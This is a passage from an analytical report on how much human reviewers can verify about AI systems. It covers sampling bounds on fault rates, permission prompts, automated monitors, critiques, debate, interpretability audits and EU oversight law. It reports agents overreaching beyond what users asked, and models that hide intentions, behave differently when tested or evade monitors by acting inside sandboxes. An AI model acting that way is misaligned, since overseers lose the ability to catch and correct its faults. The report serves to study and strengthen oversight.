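share of correct predictions with the explanation − share without it

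They expect such tests to be a bottleneck, because human studies are slow, expensive and partly subjective. The results also depend on the readers' expertise, since an explanation that makes sense to interpretability researchers may not make sense to a specialist in the subject the model is discussing, and vice versa.

None of the four tasks directly measures whether a reader notices that an explanation is false. An experimenter could measure this by replacing some explanations with ones written for a different activation on the same subject, then counting how many replacements readers report. A reader who doesn't notice the replacements has found the explanations plausible without verifying them.

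## How much can one reviewer verify in a working day?

Experiments on checking AI outputs tend to be short. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, for example, students judged ten plain-text solutions in about 11 minutes. The estimate below for a full working day is this report's own extrapolation from such experiments. It combines measured checking times and hit rates with several assumptions.

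### From clean checks to a fault rate

The number of items a reviewer can check in a day is

n = reading time / time per item

If the reviewer picks items at random, the expected share of all faults they catch is coverage × hit rate. For a widely used model this share is close to zero, and on most days the reviewer may find nothing. A day when they find no faults is still evidence about how common faults are.

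Statisticians have a shortcut for this case called the rule of three. If n random items contain no fault, the true fault rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The rule assumes that the checker never misses anything, but it is easy to adjust for a reviewer with hit rate H. If a share p of all items is faulty, each random item has a probability of p × H of leading to a correct report, so the chance of no such report in n items is

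(1 − pH)ⁿ ≈ e^(−npH)

This falls to 5% when npH is about 3, which gives

upper bound on p ≈ 3 / (n × H)

If the true fault rate were above this bound, the reviewer would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of finding no faults in n items. Missing faults has the same effect as checking fewer items, so 100 checks by a reviewer who catches 70% of faults give the same bound as 70 perfect checks. If the reviewer finds one fault, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7.

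### A day of short, easy checks

Zhou's students took an average of 64.7 seconds to check a short arithmetic solution in plain text. At that pace, a reviewer who spent six hours of an eight-hour day checking, leaving the rest for breaks and notes, would get through about 334 solutions (21,600 seconds / 64.7). See and colleagues cite a recommendation to limit continuous visual inspection to two hours, so the six hours would be split into three sessions.

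A hit rate of 70% is a reasonable starting point. It is at the lower end of the usual range for industrial inspectors and slightly above the share of wrong steps that the students located. With these figures, a day with no faults found rules out only fault rates above 3 / (334 × 0.7), or about 1.3%. If a model has a fault in one answer in 1,000, the reviewer would find none on about four days out of five.

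To show that the fault rate is below 1 in 10,000, the reviewer would need about 43,000 checks without finding a fault. That would take 128 days, or roughly half a working year.

This estimate is optimistic for two reasons. First, the students' times had a standard deviation of 40.9 seconds. A reviewer whose average was one standard deviation slower would check 205 items a day and could rule out only rates above 2.1%. Second, nine out of ten solutions the students saw were faulty, and people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare.

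False alarms take time too. A reviewer who wrongly reports 5% of sound items will report about 17 of the 334, so a "clean" day has to mean one on which no report was confirmed on follow-up. If each follow-up takes ten minutes, the average time per item rises from 64.7 to 94.7 seconds. The reviewer then checks 228 items a day, and the bound rises to 1.9%.

Time spent following up false alarms also makes a suspicious reviewer less useful than their hit rate suggests. The weapons inspectors in See's experiment caught 85% of the defective parts but rejected 35% of the good ones. With those rates and the same ten-minute follow-up, a reviewer would finish only 79 items a day and could rule out only fault rates above 4.5%.

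### Items that take longer

Most of what a reviewer of AI models has to read is longer than a school arithmetic problem. At an average reading speed, a reviewer can read about 7,000 words of a transcript in 30 minutes, and an attribution graph can take a few hours. The table repeats the calculation for such items, ignoring false alarms. The approximation is poor for so few items a day, so the bounds come from the exact formula, (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / H.

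| Time per item | Items a day | Hit rate | A clean day rules out fault rates above | Days needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64.7 seconds | 334 | 50% | 1.8% | 180 |
| 64.7 seconds | 334 | 70% | 1.3% | 128 |
| 64.7 seconds | 334 | 85% | 1.1% | 106 |
| 30 minutes | 12 | 50% | 44% | 5,000 |
| 30 minutes | 12 | 70% | 32% | 3,570 |
| 30 minutes | 12 | 85% | 26% | 2,940 |
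| 3 hours | 2 | 50% | nothing | 30,000 |
| 3 hours | 2 | 70% | nothing | 21,400 |
| 3 hours | 2 | 85% | 91% | 17,600 |

A reviewer who checks two items a day, at three hours each, gets almost no evidence of how often a model's work is faulty. Even if every item were faulty, a reviewer who catches 70% of faults would miss both 9% of the time. At 30 minutes an item, one person would need about 14 years to show that the fault rate is below 1 in 10,000.

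Time per item affects the bound far more than the hit rate does. Raising the hit rate from 50% to 85% lowers the bound by about 40%, while cutting the time from 30 minutes to about one minute lowers it by a factor of 25.

Reading faster can therefore be worthwhile even if the reviewer misses more. In the earlier example of Drury's search model, ten minutes per transcript gave a hit rate of 57% and 20 minutes gave 78%. But in six hours, the reviewer can read 36 transcripts at the faster pace and only 18 at the slower one. If the reviewer finds no faults that day, the faster pace rules out fault rates above 14%, and the slower one rules out rates above 20%.

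There must be some limit to how fast a reviewer can work, because a reader who spends 30 seconds on a transcript will not have understood it. A developer who has to approve a particular action should also prefer a slower reading. But See and colleagues note that too much inspection time leads to false alarms, just as too little leads to missed defects.

### Compared with what a model produces

By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University article *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. If each message gets one reply, a reviewer who does 334 short checks a day covers one reply in 7.5 million, or about a hundredth of a second of traffic. A reviewer who catches 70% of the faults in those replies would find about one fault in 11 million. Checking every reply once would take about 7.5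 million reviewers.

The true number of messages is probably higher by now. ChatGPT had just over 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, and a year later OpenAI reported more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* also reports that users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

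A single model, GLM-5.3-Flash from the Chinese company Zhipu, processed more than 23 trillion tokens in under a week of testing on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. The figure comes from Huxiu's *Token正在成为AI经济学的新尺度，但我们还不会统计它* (2026), a commentary on how companies count tokens. It works out to at least 3.3 trillion tokens a day, or about 2.5 trillion words if the text was English. Someone who reads for six hours at Brysbaert's average speed gets through about 86,000 words, so reading each day's text once would take almost 29 million people.

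Such counts are hard to interpret because they probably include the documents and code that users sent, often several times over, as well as the text the model wrote. Huxiu also warns that broad and narrow counts for the same company can differ almost fourfold. But even if the model wrote only 1% of those tokens, reading its output would take nearly 290,000 people.

The volume is also growing much faster than a team of reviewers could. In July 2026, Google's models were processing about 22 billion tokens a minute through the interfaces used by developers and business customers, according to the company's chief executive (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). By October the figure was nearly 32 billion, up from 7 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). A review team would have had to grow more than fourfold over that year to keep checking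 the same share.

The bound on the fault rate depends only on how many random items the reviewer checks. A clean sample of 334 replies rules out rates above 1.3% whether the model wrote 10,000 replies or 10 billion. Random sampling is therefore a sensible way to estimate how often a model goes wrong, but it is nearly useless for stopping a particular bad reply before it does harm.

At this scale, even a low rate means many faults. If 1.3% of ChatGPT's replies in mid-2025 had been faulty, that would have been about 32 million a day. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would still have meant 250,000 a day.

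A developer might reasonably want to get the rate of serious faults below one in a million, but showing this with short checks at a 70% hit rate would take one reviewer about 51 years. Factories faced the same problem earlier. In See and colleagues' paper, Drury explains that human detection becomes ineffective once defect rates fall to one in a million, and that manufacturers look for precursors instead. Even before finding a defect, they can infer from a drift in a part's average width that defects will become more common.

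For a model, a precursor might be a harmless slip, such as a misreported tool result, that becomes more frequent before serious faults do. If it occurred in 1% of items, a reviewer doing 334 short checks a day would catch about two and could notice a large increase within weeks. But somebody would first have to show that the slip predicts the serious fault. A drifting measurement leads to defects for known mechanical reasons, but it is much less clear that careless reporting leads to sabotage.

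### Adding a second reviewer

Two reviewers can estimate a fault rate better by checking different items than by checking the same ones. If each misses 30% of faults and their misses are independent, they both miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3) when they check the same items, so together they catch 91%. If they both check the same 334 items in a day and find no faults, they can rule out fault rates above about 1%. If they check different items, they catch only 70% of faults but cover 668 items, and finding none rules out rates above 0.64%. Having both check the same item makes more sense when that item matters a great deal, for example when a model asks for permission to change a hospital's records.

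The 9% is also too optimistic, because some faults are harder than others for everyone. If m is the chance that a reviewer misses a given fault, and two equally skilled reviewers judge it separately, then

share missed by both = (average of m)² + variance of m across faults

The variance is zero only if all faults are equally hard to catch. Suppose instead that nobody can recognize 20% of the faults, and each reviewer misses 12.5% of the rest. Each reviewer alone still misses 30%, but two together miss 21%, and ten together miss 20%.

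The FAA's aircraft inspections suggest that flaws can vary widely in how hard they are to find. Twelve inspectors found an average of 41% of the 64 flaws. If all the flaws had been equally hard to find and the inspectors had missed them independently, only about one flaw would have been found by just one inspector, but 13 were. On those flaws, a second inspector would have added much less than multiplying the miss rates predicts.

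The mammogram experiment by Evans and colleagues is more encouraging. Radiologists had missed 15 of 50 cancers in the clinic. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of these, and some but not all of them found each of the other eight. A second reader picked at random from these six would therefore have found between eight and 14 of the missed cancers on average, cutting the share missed from 30% to between 3% and 13%.

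That range includes the 9% of cancers that two independent readers would both be expected to miss if each missed 30%. But the laboratory readers had an easier job than a second reader in the clinic, because half of their cases had cancer, and some may have been rereading cases they had already judged. The comparison also leaves out the extra false alarms from a second reader. The estimate is reconstructed from an experiment on prevalence, so it is weaker evidence than a trial that assigned cases to one reader or two. See and colleagues list multiple inspections among the factors that affect performance but give no figure for the gain.

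Independence also depends on how the employer organizes the work. A second reviewer who sees the first one's verdict may defer to it, much as the analysts at Palisades relied on earlier reports that the signal was harmless. Sending the second reviewer only the items the first was unsure about saves time, but See's weapons inspectors gained little from this.

Pooling judgments fails when most people misread the evidence in the same way. If 60% of reviewers would choose a particular wrong explanation, a majority of three will choose it 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 will choose it 98% of the time. Readers of reasoning texts shared mistakes like this in the experiment by Levy and colleagues, where even the options that most people agreed on were usually wrong. When reviewers are likely to share a mistake, a different test of the model would help more than another reader.

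### What could make the estimate wrong

The estimate is too pessimistic if faults cluster in a place that the reviewer can identify. Suppose 1 item in 10,000 is faulty, but all the faults occur in the 1% of items where the model deletes a file. A reviewer who picks 334 items from the whole output has about a 2% chance of catching a fault. One who picks them all from the file deletions has a 90% chance, because 1 in 100 of those items is faulty. Recurring faults are also easier to find, because a reviewer who has found one can search for others like it. But the reviewer may guess the wrong place, and finding no faults in 334 file deletions is no evidence that the model's emails are free of them.

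Clustering can also make the estimate too optimistic. The formula assumes each item is drawn independently from everything the model does. If a model behaves badly either throughout a conversation or not at all, 334 replies from 20 conversations count as at most 20 independent checks. Even a reviewer who missed nothing could then rule out only rates of bad behavior above 14%.

Faults that look like normal behavior are a bigger problem. If reviewers catch only 1% of them, a day with no faults found is compatible with almost 90% of the items being faulty. If the hit rate is zero, the formula gives no bound, and hiring more reviewers doesn't help. An average hit rate can hide a rate of zero for some kinds of fault. A reviewer who catches 70% of planted faults may have a 70% chance of catching each one, or may always catch seven kinds out of ten and never the other three.

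In the second case, the estimate gets less accurate as the reviewer works. The developer fixes the faults the reviewer reports, so more and more of the remaining faults are kinds nobody can see. After a year, the reviewer could be catching almost none of the remaining faults while still catching 70% of the same planted ones.

The model may also change before the reviewer finishes. The 128 days of short checks are spread over about six months, and a clean result would describe an average over the versions in use during that time. Google, for example, announced Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in July 2026, then released Gemini 4 Argon and announced Gemini 4 Carbon in October. Thirteen reviewers could finish the same checks in ten days, but they would have to start again with each new version unless the developer had good reason to think the behavior being checked had not changed.

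Finally, the sample has to come from the behavior the developer wants to measure. If a model behaves well when it detects a test, clean test transcripts, however many there are, bound only its fault rate in tests. Random sampling from records of ordinary use largely avoids this problem, because the model has no information about which conversations a person will read later. It does not help with behavior that the records leave out, or with a model that will misbehave only in a situation that has not yet come up.

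## Which oversight schemes fit within human checking capacity?

In a day, one reviewer can check a few hundred short items, a dozen transcripts, or a couple of attribution graphs. Some oversight schemes have a person check every action, while others use people only for a few investigations before a model's release. In a third group, machines do the reading and people judge flags, critiques, or test results.

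### Approving every action

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, for instance by running commands or sending email. Many agents ask the user for permission before taking a risky action. The user then has to decide, sometimes hundreds of times a day, whether the action is safe and whether they wanted it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, accepted 93% of its permission requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a later figure of 97%. These rates alone don't show carelessness, because if 1 request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they don't approve everything.

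In one experiment, 1,053 paid testers did programming work in a test environment, knowing that they were being evaluated but not for what. Once per session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Testers may have been less careful than people protecting their own files, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most of these requests with an automatic check. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

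Hit rates were higher in two other experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

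| Experiment | Faulty requests | Faulty requests refused | Sound requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, paid testers | 1 per session | 13.6% | not reported |
| Yan, every action approved by hand | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain request | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, full event log | 6 of 12 | 67.5% | 12.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues, assembled evidence | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 14.2% |

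People refused more faulty requests when such requests were common and reviewing was their only job, as research on rare targets would predict. The tasks also differed, so prevalence can't be the whole explanation. Some of Yan's faulty requests were also fairly harmless. Of the people who approved every action by hand, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but few travelers would mind. They refused 68% of the other six faulty requests, which included reading private messages and buying a lounge pass.

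How well a person can check an agent's request depends heavily on what the request shows. In one scenario from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the request has no reason to refuse. People who also saw the user's instruction and a log of earlier events did much better. People did best with an interface that combined the relevant events into one statement, saying that the attachment contains raw rows and this action would send it. They were more suspicious with this interface than with the plain request, and also better at telling the requests apart (d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.8). The interface's advantage over the plain log was too small to be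 sure of, and when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either the log or the interface.

Better decisions also took longer, with a median of 33 seconds instead of 16. At 33 seconds each, 300 requests a day would take almost three hours. Many users avoid this by turning the requests off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that users grant it more autonomy as they gain experience. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, approving a request to run "python3 setup.py" authorizes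 whatever the script contains.

Setting rules in advance did not solve the problem in Yan's experiment. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, so most decisions came back to them later, and they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who reviewed every action. Developers can't safely learn the rules from past behavior either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

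*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two imaginary safeguards, one that sends a reviewer five actions a day to check and one that sends 500. By the 300th harmless request, the second reviewer is tired and used to clicking "approve", so the second safeguard is less safe than it seems. Human approval is a reasonable safeguard for a handful of important decisions a day, with the evidence laid out, but people who rely on it for a long stream of routine commands can't claim that it catches most of the dangerous ones.

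### Deferring to the machine

People may also approve an action because a machine proposed it, and discount evidence against it. Psychologists call this automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

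Other experiments found much weaker effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgment after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Good advice led them to correct a wrong judgment in 29. The 7% figure looks milder than Dratsch's figures partly because it is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the rate of following wrong advice was 9.0% among the general public and 3.9% among cadets at the West Point military academy. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

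Automation bias seems to depend on the kind of participant. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. Dratsch's radiologists show that expertise does not fully protect against it, but a reviewer who knows the subject and cares about the outcome will probably defer to the model less than the strongest results suggest.

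The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. Refusing an agent's request often creates extra work too, because the user has to find another way to finish the task.

### Reading a model's internals before release

Experts who study interpretability outputs before a release do so once per model version rather than hundreds of times a day, so they can spend days on a single question. They have to judge what an output suggests and which experiment could disprove that interpretation.

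Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 examined why the model had unexpectedly answered in Russian. The autoencoder's explanations suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The prompt mentioned vodka, and that word alone might have been the cause, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced it with "champagne". The model still answered in Russian. They also examined switches into four other languages, and the explanations mentioned the new language well before the model wrote in it.

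Researchers compared groups of transcripts to check the tool's reports that the model suspected it was being tested. The tool's explanations mentioned this suspicion more often in safety tests than in conversations with real users, and less often after the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic. This supports using the tool to compare two sets of transcripts, but it is much weaker evidence about what the model thought in any one of them.

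We have little data on how often such audits succeed. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues had four teams investigate the model that adds chocolate to recipes to raise its score. Three teams found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could converse with the model but had no access to its internals or training data, did not. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, and because they all studied the same faulty model, the study didn't measure how often a team would report a hidden objective in a model that had none.

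A developer who uses this scheme can claim to have found and explained particular faults. If the experts find nothing, the developer can list the hypotheses they tested, but can't claim that the model has no hidden faults, because the experts read only a tiny share of the available output.

### Judging what a machine flags

A machine can read everything, which solves the coverage problem, and then pass a small selection to people. This is triage. A machine's hit rate is usually called its recall, so

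share caught = machine recall × human hit rate

Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 1,000 are faulty. An automated monitor with 90% recall and a 0.4% false-alarm rate flags 900 faulty actions and 3,996 sound ones. At the pace of the short checks in the previous section, one person could review these in about 15 working days, while reviewing all million actions would take 3,000. Faults make up 18% of what the reviewer sees, which should help them stay alert. If the reviewer recognizes 70% of the flagged faults, the scheme catches 630 of the 1,000, or 63%. Of the other 370, the monitor misses 100 and the reviewer wrongly dismisses 270.

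These losses occur in practice. In one of Yan's groups, a model sent ten of the 18 actions to the participant for approval, including all seven that went too far. Its recall was perfect, but participants blocked only 54% of those seven. They did no better than people who reviewed all 18 actions, even though they had fewer requests to read and a much larger share of those requests were faulty.

Developers have responded by letting a model review an agent's actions and asking people only when the agent can't find an acceptable way to proceed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In the paper's example, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can do little damage. A separate model reviewed the other 720 and rejected seven. The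 agent found a safer alternative for four of these, so users had to answer three questions instead of 720.

The reviewing model caught 90% of synthetic cases in which an agent did more than the user wanted. Anthropic's similar system caught 89% of the dangerous commands that its testers saw. It did slightly worse on real cases, missing 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. When the system missed an action, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (tidy a proposed code change) does not give an agent permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

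Anthropic's experiment also shows that a human adds little when the other check catches the same things. The table sorts the 1,053 dangerous commands by who stopped them.

| | Machine blocked it | Machine allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If either the machine or the tester can stop a command, together they stop 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the machine alone. If the machine only flags commands and the tester has the final say, they stop 137, or 13%. Requiring a human to confirm every flag can therefore make the system much worse. The testers did not know that a machine had flagged anything. A warning would presumably have made them more careful, but it would need a very large effect to close that gap.

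In this scheme, people have to trust the monitor's recall. In the million-action example, the 100 faults the monitor missed are among 995,000 items that nobody will read. A reviewer who sampled 334 of those items a day with a 70% hit rate would find a fault about every 43 days, which is too slow to notice when the monitor has got worse. Developers therefore estimate recall from faults they have planted or collected, and the estimate covers only those kinds of fault. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their system does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could phrase a harmful request harmlessly or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewing model does not look.

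### Reading critiques and debates

A second model can write a specific objection to an item instead of just flagging it. The reviewer then has to decide whether the objection is correct. Fok and Weld's argument about verification implies that this should help when an objection is much quicker to check than to find. A reviewer can test "this function fails on an empty list" in a minute, but would have to redo most of the work to evaluate "the argument is unconvincing".

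The best-known trial is *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024), in which OpenAI trained a model to criticize code. The critic found about 85% of the bugs that people had inserted, while paid human reviewers found about 25%. It also reported problems that did not exist. People working with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. So people mainly removed false alarms, which is a more modest role than finding bugs but one they seem able to perform.

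OpenAI now uses such a critic to review every code change its engineers propose. Letting the model search the whole project and run code increased both the share of real problems it found and the share of its complaints that were justified. OpenAI then chose settings that favor few false alarms, because it believes engineers ignore a tool that raises too many. That is sensible for everyday bugs, but the tool won't report some real problems that it detects with low confidence, so engineers will have no complaint to check in those cases.

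How a tool presents its findings affects how much people rely on it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had people check facts with an AI assistant. Showing them the assistant's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely on it too much, while showing only the evidence it had found helped them trust it more appropriately. Hossain and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin's group in which a new display helped people find errors in agents' records faster but also made them more confident when they were wrong.

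In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested this with questions about stories that the debaters could read and quote but the judges could not read. Judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) found that two opposing AI advisers improved people's judgments of claims about COVID-19 more than a single adviser did.

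The Khan result is impressive, but it depends on a format that makes answers easier for people to judge. One of two answers was correct, and a verified quotation could often show which. A debate over whether a model has a hidden motive offers no such quotations, and the true answer may be one that neither side proposes. Critiques and debates can therefore support claims about faults that are easy to confirm once someone points them out, but for other faults the reviewer still has to decide which text sounds more plausible.

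### Checking tests instead of explanations

A reviewer can test an explanation's predictions instead of judging whether it sounds plausible. If someone claims that Claude answers in Russian when it infers that the user speaks Russian, a tester can write 100 new English prompts, half with hints that the writer is Russian, and record the predictions before running the model. If 95 predictions come true, the explanation correctly predicts the model's behavior on between 89% and 98% of similar prompts. The reviewer needs to read only the score and enough of the prompts to see that they were new and that a wrong explanation would have failed.

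*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) scores explanations in a similar way. A model uses a feature's description to predict where the feature will fire in a text, and the score is the correlation between these predictions and where the feature actually fires. For the small model Llama-3.1-8B, descriptions by a copy of the model trained to write them scored about 0.45. The reference labels that researchers normally treat as correct scored 0.43. Another model rated the similarity between the new descriptions and these labels at 76 out of 100 on average. A description can therefore closely match the accepted label while both fail to predict most of the feature's behavior.

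The same team also trained models to predict the results of interventions. They ran a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced one of its activations with the corresponding one from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded how the output changed. The explaining model had to predict whether the output would change and, if so, to what. A person can check the prediction against the result without understanding activations, and a computer can repeat the check thousands of times.

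Machine-checked proofs take this furthest. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, so a person reads only the theorem and its definitions. This is far less text, but mistakes in it can go unnoticed. A proof that a program never deletes a file "without permission" is of little use if the definition of permission includes anything the user approved last week. People are also not very good at this kind of reading. In the capture-the-flag experiment, they judged only 45% of short formal specifications correctly. Engineers can prove things about a program that a model wrote, but nobody knows how to write "this model is not deceptive" as a theorem.

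Testing uses human time well because one well-designed test can replace thousands of readings. It can also support precise claims, such as how well an explanation predicts a model's behavior on a given kind of prompt. The overseer must then judge whether the test was a good one, because a test on the wrong inputs can give a precise but irrelevant score. Two annotators agreed much less about whether test plans were sound than about the quality of written explanations.

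### AI agents as auditors

Designing and running the tests also takes time, so developers have begun to hand that work to AI agents. An auditing agent talks to the model it is investigating, applies interpretability tools, forms hypotheses and writes a report. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested this approach on the chocolate-adding model. A single investigation found the hidden objective 13% of the time, which rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many investigations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found that agents with natural language autoencoders discovered the cause of this model's behavior more often than agents with other tools. Some did so without access to its training data.

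Even a low success rate can be useful, because agents can repeat an investigation hundreds of times. But each run produces a report, and a person who receives 100 reports with 100 different suspicions still has too much to read. If another model combines the reports, the person depends on that model's judgment of which suspicions were worth keeping.

Barez and colleagues propose guardrails for automated interpretability and discuss how to combine it with human analysis. They also list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability work. The measurements above suggest two useful guardrails. An auditing agent should deliver each finding as an experiment that someone else can rerun, so that the reviewer can check the result instead of relying on the agent's explanation. Its developers should also regularly test it on models with a known fault and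 models without one, to measure both how often it finds real faults and how often it reports faults that don't exist.

### What European law asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk uses such as hiring, law enforcement and health care. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. For some biometric identification systems, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

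People can stop a system, and with enough time and a clear standard they can catch a good share of ordinary errors. The evidence is less encouraging for noticing rare anomalies and for interpreting the output of a system they can't otherwise check. Knowing about automation bias doesn't seem to protect people enough. NEJM Clinician summarizes a randomized trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received flawed advice from ChatGPT still reasoned significantly worse about their cases than those who received sound advice.

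In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* calls the law's approach empirically naive at best. Its example is a fictional system, DocBot, that diagnoses 90% of cases correctly and is overseen by doctors who would be right in 80%. In 1,000 cases, DocBot makes 100 errors. A doctor who corrects 70 of them improves the results only if they wrongly overrule fewer than 70 of the 900 correct diagnoses, or about 7.8%. In the experiments on approving agents' actions, people refused between 6% and 14% of sound requests, so many real overseers might overrule too many correct decisions to improve the results.

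The article also raises the concern that people trust an AI system more when a human oversees it, whether or not the human improves anything. A patient may accept DocBot's diagnosis because a doctor signed it, even if the doctor had 30 seconds and no way to check. Article 14 requires measures that suit the risk and the setting, and an employer could meet it with any of the schemes above. It would help if the employer also had to measure how many faults its overseers catch.

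### How much do people need to understand?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers need something like a brain scan for AI models, because a model's behavior may not reveal a tendency to deceive or to seek power. He set the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. An obvious objection is that a single model has millions of features, too many for anyone to read. Amodei replies that AI systems can label the features, and he cites an exercise in which teams, some using interpretability tools, found a fault that colleagues had planted in a model. This is a fair reply about the amount of reading, but it leaves open how often the labels are wrong and whether the teams would have found a fault that nobody had planted.

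Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, expects less. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that the tools have too many errors and blind spots to rule out deception, and that they should be one layer of defense among several. Every other method has serious weaknesses too, he says, and a tool that looks inside the model can catch some things that tests of behavior miss. Combining unreliable layers helps if they fail on different cases, which developers can measure. Anthropic's human testers caught just 6 of the 116 commands that the automatic check had allowed, so as a second layer they added almost nothing. Interpretability might do much better, but a developer should report how many faults it catches that the other layers miss, as well as its overall hit rate.

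Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), doubt that a large model has an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They compare models with other complex systems that are hard to describe briefly in terms of their parts. They say researchers can instead work from the top down, for example by finding broad patterns of activation that go with dishonesty and using them to monitor or steer the model. A person would then check how well a pattern predicts dishonest answers, without understanding how the model produces it. This fits the evidence on human limits better than reading circuits one by one, though somebody still has to supply examples of dishonesty to find the pattern.

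Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* that people who hand their reasoning to AI for long enough lose the ability to oversee it. They define a "cognitive integrity threshold" as the least a person must understand about a task to keep meaningful oversight of it. Below that level, the person can still operate the system but can no longer tell what went wrong or recover from it. They say more accurate AI does not solve this, because rarer failures give people fewer chances to practice.

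Lin and colleagues say the threshold depends on the overseer's role and doesn't require people to reconstruct the AI system's full reasoning. A software developer doesn't need to remember every detail of a programming language, but should know which conditions must always hold in the program and how it could fail. People can plausibly hold that much in mind, and similar knowledge helped aircraft inspectors find cracks where they expected them. The claim that oversight collapses suddenly below some level is more speculative. An employer could look for such a level by regularly giving overseers a faulty case with the AI assistance switched off and recording whether they can still find the fault and say what to do about it.
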